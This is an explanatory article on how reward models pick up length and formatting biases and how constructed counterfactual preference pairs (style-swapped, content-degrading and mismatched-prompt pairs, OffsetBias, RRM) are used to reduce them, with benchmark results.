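# Style-swapped counterfactual preference pairs for training reward models

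## How style gets into a reward model

A reward model is a neural network, usually a retrained language model, that reads a prompt and a response and scores the quality of the response. Companies and researchers use that score to train chatbots and to choose among their answers. Reward models learn from examples of which answers people preferred, and the preferred answer is often also the longer one or the one with bullet points. A model can therefore learn to reward length and bullet points themselves. One remedy is to train on style-swapped counterfactual preference pairs, which are deliberately built so that two responses have the same content in different styles and favouring either style gives the model no advantage in training.

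### Learning from comparisons

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. To make a pair, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses, then labels the better response chosen and the other rejected. The annotator is often a language model, which is cheaper. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to build the reward model. Developers copy a language model and replace the layers that predict the next word with a linear layer that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x.

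A formula from a 1952 statistics paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry ties these scores to the choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices likely, which means minimising, over all pairs, the loss

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

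If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, its chance is 88% and the loss is 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. The loss also doesn't account for why one response won, so the model can lower it by using any feature that tends to differ between winners and losers, whether or not that feature has to do with quality.

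Some reward models compare two responses directly instead of giving each a separate score. Such a pairwise model reads the prompt and both responses together, marked A and B, and picks a winner. Its probability of answering "A" serves as the preference. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) chose this design in *RRM* because it had outperformed Bradley-Terry models, which it generalises. They had to shuffle the order of the responses at random, since otherwise the model could learn that A tends to win. Researchers call both designs reward models, and both learn from the same preference pairs.

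Reward models have three main uses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an optimiser updates the language model to maximise its expected score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference pairs, the reward model can supply the labels. Liu and colleagues, for example, sampled five responses per prompt and used the highest-scoring one as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response.

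All of these push the language model towards whatever scores well, even where the score is wrong. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Lists to Emojis* that a language model in training can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content, so a small bias in the reward model can become a large one in the chatbot.

### What the labels reward

An artifact is a feature that predicts the label without making the response better. Length is the best-documented artifact. Liu and colleagues trained on a mixture of about 700,000 pairs from eight public sources, and the chosen response was longer than the rejected one in around 60% of them. This is typical of open preference datasets, for which *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a range of 56 to 63%. The paper adds that reward models trained on such data turn the mild imbalance into a strong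 correlation between length and score.

Zhang and colleagues also counted formatting in a mixture from the same eight sources and in three other datasets. Each cell below lists chosen responses first, then rejected ones.

| Data | Who labelled | Average words | Contain a list | Contain bold type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 700,000-pair mixture | mixed | 167 / 140 | 15.0% / 10.8% | 2.4% / 1.7% |
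| Chatbot Arena votes | people | 192 / 160 | 38.8% / 31.7% | 7.6% / 4.5% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 34.5% / 27.9% | 3.2% / 2.6% |
| AlpacaEval comparisons | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 61.7% / 50.0% | 42.8% / 16.8% |

The gap for bold type in the last row is very large, though some of it probably reflects strong models that also happen to format heavily. UltraFeedback has smaller gaps than AlpacaEval despite having the same judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because its labels average separate grades for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, which leaves less room for a general impression. Some imbalances run the other way, such as emojis in the big mixture, which appear slightly more often in the rejected responses.

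Averages over whole datasets understate the stylistic bias a reward model can exploit, because in many pairs both responses have lists or neither does. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked only at pairs where just one response had the feature being studied. They used a sample of 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, which many leading open reward models are trained on. Annotators chose the response with list-style structure in 65.5% of such pairs, and the response with jargon in 54.4%.

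None of this proves that annotators were wrong, since the people and models who write good answers may also tend to use lists. But it does mean that a very crude reward model can score reasonably well. Liu and colleagues point out that if 80% of winning responses were longer, a model could reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments in which language models read text. The real figure is about 60%, so counting tokens gives about 60% accuracy. That is better than it sounds, because Lambert and colleagues put the best attainable accuracy on two older preference test sets at only 60 to 70%, given how often annotators disagree with one another. Testing on held-out data from the same source won't reveal the problem, since longer responses win more often there too.

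Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the reward for length depends on how often the longer response wins. If a model can detect only which response is longer and adds a fixed bonus b to that response's score, the loss is lowest at b = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the fraction of pairs the longer response wins. This bonus is zero only when p = 0.5. For p = 0.6, it is 0.41 points, and the average loss falls from 0.693 without the bonus to 0.673. For p = 0.8, it is 1.39 points, and the loss falls to 0.500.

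A real reward model can also use content, so its length bonus will depend on how well length still predicts preferences after the model accounts for content. Sometimes the data cannot determine this. Liu and colleagues prove that if quality and an artifact are perfectly correlated, a model that uses the artifact fits as well as one that ignores it. More data of the same kind would not help distinguish the two models, but data in which style and quality are not perfectly correlated would.

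A small amount of biased data may be enough to teach a reward model a style preference. Zhang and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every example containing the pattern under study, either lists or bold type, and trained a reward model on the rest. They tested it on 200 pairs per pattern, each pair identical except that one response had the pattern. The model picked the list version 51% of the time and the bold version 57.5%. They then added training pairs in which the chosen response had the pattern and an otherwise identical rejected response did not. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the training data, the model picked the list version 77.5% of the time and the bold version 88%.

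Those added pairs were style-swapped and labelled to favour the style. If so few can install a bias, pairs built the same way but labelled differently might remove one, though that may not be as easy. The first model had no bold text in its training data but still slightly favoured bold, so deleting the examples with bold text was not enough to remove the bias.

### Three kinds of constructed pair

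A counterfactual pair consists of two examples that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one respect, so that the second represents what the first would have been with that one change. The two responses in an ordinary preference pair typically come from different models or different attempts, and differ in facts, order, tone and length all at once. A correlation between length and winning, for example, therefore mixes the effect of length with the effects of the other differences.

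Suppose the prompt is "Why do we have leap years?" and the response is "A year lasts about 365.24 days, so an extra day every four years or so keeps the calendar in step with the seasons."

To make a style-swapped pair, a developer prompts a language model, called the rewriter, to put the same answer in another style. Here it might return a bold heading over three bullets on the length of the year, the extra day and the seasons. The facts are unchanged, so neither version is better. The developer can give the pair a tie label, which trains the reward model to score both versions equally. Or the developer can create a flipped pair by labeling the bulleted version the loser, on the theory that the reward model already overrates bullets and this will counteract the bias. Strictly speaking, the label on a flipped pair is false, because the plain version is no better.

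A content-degrading pair matches the original response with a version that has the same style but worse content. For example, replacing "the seasons" with "the Moon" makes the answer wrong without changing its tone or layout, and barely changes its length. The original is the chosen response. Training needs pairs like this, in which the scores should differ, because a reward model trained only on ties could satisfy them by giving every response the same score.

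To make a mismatched-prompt pair, the developer keeps the response and changes the prompt. If the prompt becomes "How do I get limescale out of a kettle?", the leap-year answer, however well formatted, should lose to any sensible answer that suggests vinegar. If the other response is about the capital of Peru, the two should tie, because neither answers the question. Developers can make these pairs by shuffling an existing dataset, without a rewriter, and the robust reward model (RRM) of Liu and colleagues is trained on pairs of this kind.

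Even in this small example, keeping the content the same takes some care. If the bulleted version says "every four years" instead of "every four years or so", it is slightly less accurate, and the two versions no longer differ only in style. A change the rewriter makes without being asked is an off-target change, and a reward model may learn from it as readily as from the change the developer wanted.

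### How researchers test for it

Five tests come up often in this work. One is RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, in which each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Its sections are Chat, Chat Hard (trick questions and near-miss answers), Safety and Reasoning, plus some older test sets at half weight. A reward model gets an item right by scoring the chosen response higher, so random guessing would get about 50% right.

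*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, uses 1,865 mostly new prompts in six domains. One domain, Ties, has questions with many equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. In the other five, the reward model has to find the one correct response among four, which lowers the score expected from guessing to 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

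*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters RewardBench items and measures how far a reward model's accuracy drops. Its 28 transformations preserve the meaning or at least the ranking of the two responses, and include paraphrases, typos, stray quotation marks and renamed variables in code. One transformation revealed an artifact in RewardBench's maths items, where every correct answer was in a LaTeX box and every wrong one was under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%.

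*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of style most directly. It presents each correct and each incorrect answer in three styles (concise, detailed plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting) and compares every version of one with every version of the other. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the same style as the incorrect answer in the Normal split, and the plainer style in the Hard split.

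In one example from the paper, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to a false version that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version of the false sentence got 4.66, higher than the correct one.

GPT-4o made the plainer versions in the Hard split by removing the Markdown and then summarising the result. In the chat section, the summaries of correct answers average 40 tokens, compared with 351 for the detailed text. Because summaries leave things out, some of the apparent preference for length may be a preference for completeness, though preferring a complete wrong answer to a correct summary is still an error.

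The fifth test, length-controlled AlpacaEval, grades chatbots, so it shows how a reward model has affected the chatbot trained or filtered with it. GPT-4 Turbo compares the chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression to those verdicts and sets its length term to zero, which estimates the win rate had both answers been equally long. Asking the baseline model to be verbose instead of concise raised its raw win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The method corrects only for length, so a chatbot can still gain from bold type and lists.

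A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of a good result on another. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists an older 27-billion-parameter model that scores 94.3% on RewardBench but 42.1% on the Hard split of RM-Bench, which is worse than random guessing. The best new model in the same paper scores 97.8% and 93.5%. A high score on the Hard split is therefore possible, at least for a team that can curate 26 million preference pairs and then reuse some of the discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

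Models trained on smaller public datasets still lag behind. Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on the earlier Skywork data, and it scored 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard before any correction. The five open reward models that Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to correct in *BiasReducer* averaged 52.5% on Hard.

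## Edited training pairs before September 2024

The idea of correcting artifacts with edited examples comes from text classification, where a model assigns a label to a passage, such as positive or negative for a film review. Classifiers also pick up artifacts. If most reviews of horror films in the training data are negative, a classifier can lower its loss by treating the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review, and it may then mislabel a positive review of a horror film.

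### Editing text to flip its label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to break such associations. They took about 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, half of them positive, and asked workers to rewrite each one so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker turned one of the "worst" scenes in a sports film into one of the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Each edit took about five minutes and cost $0.65.

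Any text the worker leaves unchanged then appears under both labels. A negative review that contains the word "horror" is paired with a positive version that also contains it, so the word does not predict the label within these pairs.

The table gives accuracy (%) on original reviews, then on edited ones. The linear classifier is a support vector machine, which adds up a weight for each word. BERT is a neural network that Google had already trained on a large body of text.

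| Training reviews | Linear classifier | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,700 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 / 91.2 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7 / 87.3 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 / 54.3 | 90.2 / 86.1 |

A linear classifier trained only on original reviews did no better than guessing on edited ones, and doubling the amount of original data hardly helped. Adding edited reviews instead raised its accuracy on edited reviews to 87.3% and lowered its accuracy on original reviews by 1.4 points. Words like "horror", "script" and "romantic" were no longer among its strongest signals. BERT had much less room to improve, perhaps because it had already been trained on so much other text.

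Some of the improvement on edited reviews must come from training on edits by the same people. Text from other sources is a fairer test, and BERT still did better on it when trained on the half-edited data than on the same amount of original data. It scored 85.1% against 80.0% on Amazon product reviews, 82.9% against 79.3% on tweets, and 89.4% against 85.3% on Yelp reviews.

Kaushik and colleagues also edited data for natural language inference, a task closer to reward modelling because the classifier has to relate two texts. It decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis could label 69% of a standard dataset correctly, about twice the rate of guessing. Workers edited one sentence and kept the other, so that the same hypothesis appeared with different premises and different labels. A hypothesis-only classifier trained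 on the edited pairs did no better than guessing. Mismatched-prompt pairs apply the same method to reward models, with the prompt as the premise and the response as the hypothesis.

In both tasks the workers changed the substance and left the rest alone, as in a content-degrading pair. Style-swapped pairs do the reverse.

### When the edits are too much alike

Edited examples helped less for inference than for film reviews. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a more extensively pretrained version of BERT, on the 8,300 original and edited examples from Kaushik and colleagues, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. The edited set gave no advantage on inference problems drawn from other kinds of text, though it did beat the 1,700 original examples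 alone. One likely reason is repetition, since an edited sentence is mostly the same as the original. The edited set contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary one.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a deeper problem, which is that edited pairs can make a relevant feature look irrelevant. If the premise is that a woman stands next to her two children, who are eating pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something, a worker can flip the label from entailment to contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Only the verb predicts the label across this pair. The word "two" appears under both labels, so it looks as irrelevant as "horror" did in the film reviews. But the number also matters, because "three children are eating something" would contradict the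 premise too.

A small calculation shows why these cases cannot be distinguished from the data. If the two labels are coded as +1 and −1, a feature might average m in original examples labelled +1 and −m in those labelled −1. The editor flips the label without changing the feature, so the averages swap in the edited copies. Pooling equal numbers of originals and copies gives an average of (m − m) / 2 = 0 under either label, and a linear model fitted by least squares gives the feature no weight. This is correct if the feature is spurious, but not if it is meaningful and the editors happened not to change it. Joshi and He prove that in such a linear model, when the edited features carry too little of the real signal, training on the edits produces larger errors than training without them.

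They then looked for the effect in real data by sorting the edits into types and training RoBERTa on one type at a time, with 1,400 examples per run. The model trained only on insertions scored 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary data. It did worse than the ordinary-data model on edits that replaced words (67.8% compared with 75.2%) and on edits that changed a negation (55.0% compared with 69.3%). Mixing more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 raised accuracy on outside data. Beyond about 2,000 examples, however, ordinary data overtook the edited data.

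Editors can also strengthen an artifact. Adding "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another, and sentences with a negation were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the original data. Joshi and He tested models on sentences that contain a negation but do not contradict the premise. Accuracy was 63.3% after ordinary training and 55.7% after training on the edited data. Huang and colleagues had seen a similar drop on a separate negation test.

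A reward model might likewise learn to check dates and little else if every bad answer in a set of content-degrading pairs had a wrong date. One response was to have language models write the edits and let them make larger changes. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) did this for sentiment classification, and in some settings its generated reviews worked better as training data than the hand-edited ones.

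### Swapping the instruction

*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Contrast Instructions, a test for reward models that pairs questions that look alike but need different answers. In one pair, the first question asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the second asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). The researchers found these pairs automatically in datasets for question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. They turned each instruction into a vector and kept pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, which excludes unrelated instructions and near-duplicates.

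A reward model can fail this test in two ways. It may score the red, green and blue answer above "cyan, magenta and yellow" when the question is about subtractive colours, or it may score "cyan, magenta and yellow" higher for the question about additive colours than for the one about subtractive colours. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA were right 53.6% of the time on the first comparison and 49.4% on the second; guessing gives 50% on either. Three of the researchers, voting on a sample of 100, were right 82.8% and 81.7% of the time.

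The second figure is less alarming than it looks because the Bradley-Terry loss compares only scores for the same prompt. Ordinary training therefore doesn't determine how a response's score under one prompt should compare with its score under another. The first figure is harder to explain, since it involves two responses to a single prompt, as in training. In ordinary preference data, though, both responses usually address the prompt, so a model can do well without checking that they do.

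Shen and colleagues also trained on pairs of this kind, which they built from their training data. Accuracy rose to 64.2% and 62.9%, but they call this comparison unfair because the training pairs had the same format as the test. Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%, so a developer who checked only those pairs would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

They then used reinforcement learning to train two chatbots, one with a standard reward model and one with a more consistent one. Human raters scored the second chatbot's answers at 57.8% for usefulness, compared with 50.9% for the first, and saw almost no difference in relevance or factual accuracy. It is unclear how much the contrasting pairs contributed to this result, because the more consistent reward model was trained on them according to the main text, but an appendix describes one trained on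 responses with synonyms substituted.

### Attractive wrong answers

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) started from the mistakes of judge models, language models that read two responses and pick the better one. They collected cases where six such models chose the wrong response, guessed at the cause, and tested each guess on further examples. Six biases survived:

- **Length:** preferring the longer response.
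- **Concreteness:** preferring figures, citations and technical terms.
- **Empty reference:** preferring an invented summary when the user forgot to attach the text.
- **Content continuation:** preferring a response that carries on a supplied text instead of doing the task.
- **Nested instruction:** preferring an answer to a question inside that text.
- **Familiar knowledge:** preferring a well-known fact or saying to what the user asked for.

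The researchers turned these into EvalBiasBench, an 80-item test. To make training data, they first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that displayed a particular bias, but it had trouble making them difficult enough. Asking for particular kinds of error worked better, and they settled on two methods.

To create off-topic responses, GPT-4 writes a new instruction that resembles the original. It also checks that the two instructions are for different tasks. The chosen response answers the original instruction and comes from the weaker GPT-3.5 or an existing dataset. The rejected response is GPT-4's answer to the new instruction. In one pair, the user asks for ten ways to save energy. The chosen response is a plain list of ten, and the rejected response is a longer, more polished list of ways to save water.

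To produce an erroneous response, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes an answer that looks right but has a specified fault: a wrong fact, a missing part, an irrelevant part, an incomplete treatment or a slight drift from the question. One such answer, on how to open an online store, begins by saying that you need a physical shop. The chosen response comes from an existing dataset, and GPT-4 checks that the rejected one is wrong.

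A final filter discarded any pair that both GPT-3.5 and a judge trained on ordinary data got right. Together the checks removed about 60% of the generated pairs and left 8,504, of which 3,062 were off-topic and 5,442 erroneous.

These pairs have true labels, unlike flipped pairs, but their style isn't held constant. The two responses usually come from different models and differ in length and polish as well as correctness. In 2025, developers of content-degrading pairs tried harder to keep style constant.

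Park and colleagues trained one judge on 268,000 ordinary examples and another on the same data plus OffsetBias, which raised accuracy on EvalBiasBench from 66.3% to 85.0%. When they left out the off-topic pairs, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 67.2% on LLMBar, an older test of misleading answers, but barely changed on two other tests. This is probably because they adapted their method for making off-topic pairs from the one used to build part of LLMBar. Leaving out the erroneous pairs lowered accuracy by three to five points on all three tests.

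They trained a new reward model on OffsetBias and 71,500 older pairs, then averaged its weights with those of an existing reward model. The table compares the existing model with the merged one.

| Test | Existing model (%) | Merged model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench: Chat | 99.4 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench: Chat Hard | 65.1 | 80.7 |
| RewardBench: Safety | 87.8 | 89.0 |
| RewardBench: Reasoning | 86.4 | 90.6 |
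| EvalBiasBench: length | 41.2 | 82.4 |
| EvalBiasBench: familiar knowledge | 91.7 | 58.3 |
| EvalBiasBench: all six biases | 71.3 | 77.5 |

The gains on length and Chat Hard are large, though RewardBench takes some of its items from LLMBar. The large drop on familiar knowledge amounts to only four of twelve items. A bigger weakness is that Park and colleagues did not merge in a model trained without OffsetBias as a control, so some of the change may come from the averaging.

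In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) included all 8,504 OffsetBias pairs in their collection of about 82,000 pairs. A 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on that collection scored 91.4% on Chat Hard, while the same base model trained on the older 700,000-pair mixture scored 71.7%. They did not train a model without the OffsetBias pairs, which made up a tenth of the data, so it is unknown how much those pairs contributed to the gain.

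The collection did not get rid of style bias, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found a preference for lists in it. Park and colleagues had suspected that judges favour bullet points and a friendly tone, but dropped both ideas because most of the models they tested did not lose accuracy on such examples. Their method depended on someone first noticing a bias and then confirming it. They also warned that a collection of counterexamples introduces its own bias in the opposite direction, and recommended using it only alongside other data.

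That opposite bias could include penalising GPT-4's style. GPT-4 wrote nearly nine in ten of the rejected responses, so a reward model could rank many pairs correctly by scoring that style lower, without detecting the error. Park and colleagues considered this a possible and welcome reason for their results, since GPT-4 had written most of the preferred responses in other datasets. They did not measure how much of the improvement came from it. Kaushik and colleagues had measured how recognisable their human edits were, and found that BERT could tell an edited film review from an original 77.3% of the time. Comparable measurements of language models' off-target changes came later.

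## Responses paired with the wrong prompt, 2024

Park and colleagues used GPT-4 to write most of their wrong answers, so most of the rejected responses shared its style. Any response in a preference dataset becomes a wrong answer when it is paired with a prompt it doesn't fit, so the dataset can supply wrong answers in every style it contains. In September 2024 Liu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, used this to build their robust reward model (RRM). Their method needs no new annotator labels or list of suspected biases.

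### A causal graph of preference

Liu and colleagues begin with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first affects the second. It has six quantities:

- X is the prompt.
- Y₁ and Y₂ are the two responses.
- S is a number for how much better one response meets the needs of the prompt than the other does.
- A is a number for the artifacts, such as length or bold type, that anyone could measure in the responses without seeing the prompt.
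- C is the label, which is 1 if the annotator prefers Y₁ and 0 otherwise.

Arrows run from the prompt and the responses to S, from the responses alone to A, and from S to C. Another arrow may run from A to C, but not in a reward model that judges only how well a response meets the prompt.

Ordinary preference data can't always settle the question, and the algebra behind this is short. Suppose the probability that C = 1 is σ(βS + α), so that artifacts have no effect. Suppose also that artifacts rise and fall exactly in step with quality, so that A = kS + c. Then

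βS + α = (β − k)S + A + (α − c).

The left side ignores A and the right side gives it a weight of 1, but both give the same probability for every pair in the data. Their probabilities differ only for pairs in which quality and style don't go together, such as a short correct answer against a long wrong one. In real data the longer response wins only about 60% of the time, so length and quality can't be perfectly correlated. The proof doesn't show how much of this ambiguity a typical dataset contains.

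If no arrow runs from A to C, then A adds no information about the label for someone who already knows both responses, or for someone who knows S. These conditions suggest two kinds of new training example. A developer can keep a pair of responses and change the prompt, so that the label changes while the style stays the same, or keep an on-topic response as the winner and vary the style of the loser.

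### Fourteen new triplets from each example

Liu and colleagues produce both kinds by shuffling the dataset twice and lining up the shuffled copies with the original, so that each example gets two random partners. They call a prompt with two responses a triplet. The three examples contain three prompts and six responses, which make 3 × 15 = 45 possible triplets. They keep the 15 that use the first example's prompt. One of these is the original, which leaves 14 new triplets.

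Suppose the prompt is again "Why do we have leap years?", and its two partners are the question about limescale and one about the capital of Peru. Each of the three prompts has a chosen and a rejected response. When two responses are compared, the label depends on how many of them fit the prompt. If both fit, they keep their original label. If only one fits, it is labeled as preferred. If neither fits, they are labeled as a tie.

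| Responses shown under the leap-year prompt | Triplets | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both leap-year responses | 1 (the original) | Original label |
| Chosen leap-year response and a borrowed one | 4 | Leap-year response wins |
| Rejected leap-year response and a borrowed one | 4 | Leap-year response wins |
| Two borrowed responses | 6 | Tie |

In four of the triplets, the winner is a response that an annotator had rejected. Liu and colleagues assume it is still an acceptable answer, since a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. Two of the six ties keep a real preference pair, either both limescale responses or both Peru responses, and change only the prompt. The other four compare a limescale response with a Peru response, so the content differs as well as the style.

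Each shuffle uses every example exactly once as a partner, so across the whole dataset each response wins four of the triplets that have one on-topic response and loses four. The winners and losers in those triplets therefore have the same average length, the same share of bullet points, and the same average for any other feature that depends only on the response. The method's main attraction is that it also balances features nobody has noticed.

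The effect is large for a model that can detect only which response is longer. Its best length bonus was 0.41 points on the original pairs. In the new triplets, the longer response wins about half the time, counting a tie as half a win. Over all 15 triplets it wins about 50.7% of the time, and the best bonus falls to 0.03. However, a real reward model can also recognise the topic of a response, which matters a great deal.

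### The filter

Fourteen triplets for each of 700,000 pairs would come to 9.8 million, and most would be too easy to teach a reward model much. Liu and colleagues therefore first trained an ordinary pairwise reward model, starting from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open chatbot from Google with 9 billion parameters. They ran this model on a random half of the new triplets and kept those where its predicted probability differed by at least 0.2 from the correct one, which is 1 for a winner and 0.5 for either side of a tie. This means they kept a triplet with one on-topic response if the model gave that response at most an 80% chance of winning, and a tie if the model gave either side at least a 70% chance.

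With the original pairs included, the training set grew to 2.4 million examples, so about 1.7 million of the 4.9 million triplets that the model checked, roughly a third, must have been kept. Liu and colleagues then trained the RRM with the same recipe as the ordinary model, in one pass over the data. That pass took 3.4 times as many updates as one over the 700,000 original pairs, and they had no control model with extra updates on ordinary pairs. The extra updates probably don't explain the results, because they had found that one pass worked best.

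The filter also upsets the balance that the shuffling created. Chosen responses are shorter on average than rejected ones in the filtered training set, whereas they are longer in the original data. This is probably because a model that overrates length is least certain when the on-topic response is short and the borrowed one is long, so the filter keeps those triplets. The data then trains the model against length much as flipped pairs would, though the direction results from the first model's mistakes rather than a developer's choice.

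The filter can miss small biases. A length bonus of 0.41 gives the longer of two tied responses a 60% chance of winning, which is only 0.1 from the target, so the filter discards the tie. The filter also keeps some wrong labels. A response such as "Could you tell me more?" may fit a prompt it wasn't written for, and an ordinary model that scores it well there appears to be wrong.

### Accuracy on RewardBench

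Liu and colleagues tested the method at two sizes. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used RRM as a baseline for their own method in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. They trained the RRM from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four public preference datasets. The table gives accuracy (%) for the ordinary model, then for the RRM.

| RewardBench section | Gemma-2, 9B | Gemma-2, 2B | Llama-3.1, 8B (Sun and colleagues) |
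| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 97.77 / 96.51 | 96.49 / 97.21 | 94.69 / 97.49 |
| Chat Hard | 51.54 / 65.57 | 42.54 / 49.01 | 48.79 / 49.67 |
| Safety | 78.54 / 83.90 | 72.70 / 72.71 | 75.29 / 83.28 |
| Reasoning | 94.58 / 90.62 | 72.30 / 70.08 | 93.98 / 86.21 |
| Plain average | 80.61 / 84.15 | 71.01 / 72.25 | 78.19 / 79.16 |

The 9-billion-parameter model improved by 3.5 points on average, mostly because of a 14-point gain on Chat Hard. That gain was half as large at 2 billion parameters and almost vanished in the version by Sun and colleagues. Their overall score, which is not the plain average of the four sections, fell from 82.90% to 82.50%. Whether RRM improved their results therefore depends on how much weight Reasoning gets.

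Accuracy on Reasoning fell in all three cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that prompt-free artifacts affect mathematics and code less than other answers, which would explain the lack of a gain but not the decline. Accuracy may have fallen because both answers in a Reasoning item address the same problem and one contains a mistake, while triplets with an off-topic response give a model no practice at finding mistakes. Another possible explanation, more favourable to RRM, is that it relies less on formatting. Wu and colleagues found that formatting reveals the correct answers in RewardBench's maths items, so a model that relied less on it could score lower without being worse at judging maths. Testing both models with the formats of right and wrong answers swapped would help to separate these explanations.

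Sun and colleagues also measured average loss, which depends on both a model's accuracy and its confidence. On Chat Hard, the loss was 1.04 for the ordinary model and 1.43 for their RRM, while a model that always answered 50% would get 0.69. The RRM was right about as often as the ordinary model, but it was more confident when it was wrong.

### Shorter answers that win more often

The effect on chatbots was much larger. For the best-of-N rows below, Gemma-2-9b-it wrote 8 or 64 answers to each AlpacaEval instruction and the reward model chose one. For the DPO rows, the reward model labelled pairs of Gemma's answers, and Liu and colleagues trained Gemma on the labelled pairs. ODIN is an earlier reward model with separate outputs for quality and length.

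| Use | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 8 | Ordinary | 36.87 | 50.14 | 3,072 |
| Best of 8 | RRM | 47.68 | 53.19 | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 40.52 | 57.62 | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 62.82 | 63.03 | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.46 | 41.07 | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN | 48.29 | 37.13 | 1,559 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.49 | 43.31 | 1,723 |
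| DPO | RRM without ties | 51.73 | 43.24 | 1,722 |

The answers the RRM chose were about 40% shorter and still won more often before any correction for length. The raw gains are small, between two and five points, but the judge in this test tends to favour longer answers, so a much shorter answer would normally win less often. The best-of-N comparison isolates the effect of the reward model especially well because the same chatbot wrote the candidates for both reward models. The candidates included long answers, and the RRM gave higher scores to shorter ones.

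The tests also agree only loosely for the smaller reward models. At 2 billion parameters, RRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 1.2 points, but when Liu and colleagues used that model to choose the best of 64 answers, the length-controlled win rate rose from 47.32% to 60.42%.

The last row of the table comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure its effect. Without the tie triplets, the length-controlled win rate fell by 0.76 points. This drop is too small to be meaningful, since a win rate near 50% on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of ten, the chatbot scored higher without the ties (8.44 against 8.31). It did slightly worse on the first turn (8.65 against 8.70) and better on the second (8.21 against 7.87). With the ordinary reward model, the chatbot scored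 7.27.

There is little sign that the ties helped, though in theory they are the most direct way to teach a model that style is irrelevant. Almost all of the improvement came from the triplets with one on-topic response, after the filter kept only the difficult ones.

### A planted phrase

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on a bias they had added themselves. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of a random 10% of the chosen responses, then trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM on the altered data. Next they took 8 or 64 of Gemma's answers to each AlpacaEval instruction and added the phrase to 5, 10, 20 or 50% of them at random. They counted how often each model's highest-scoring answer began with the phrase. If the phrase had no effect on a model's scores, it would appear in the highest-scoring answers about as often as in the others.

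The RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. In another test, the researchers put 10% of the chosen responses in bold and added an emoji to 10%, and the RRM again picked answers with the emoji less often.

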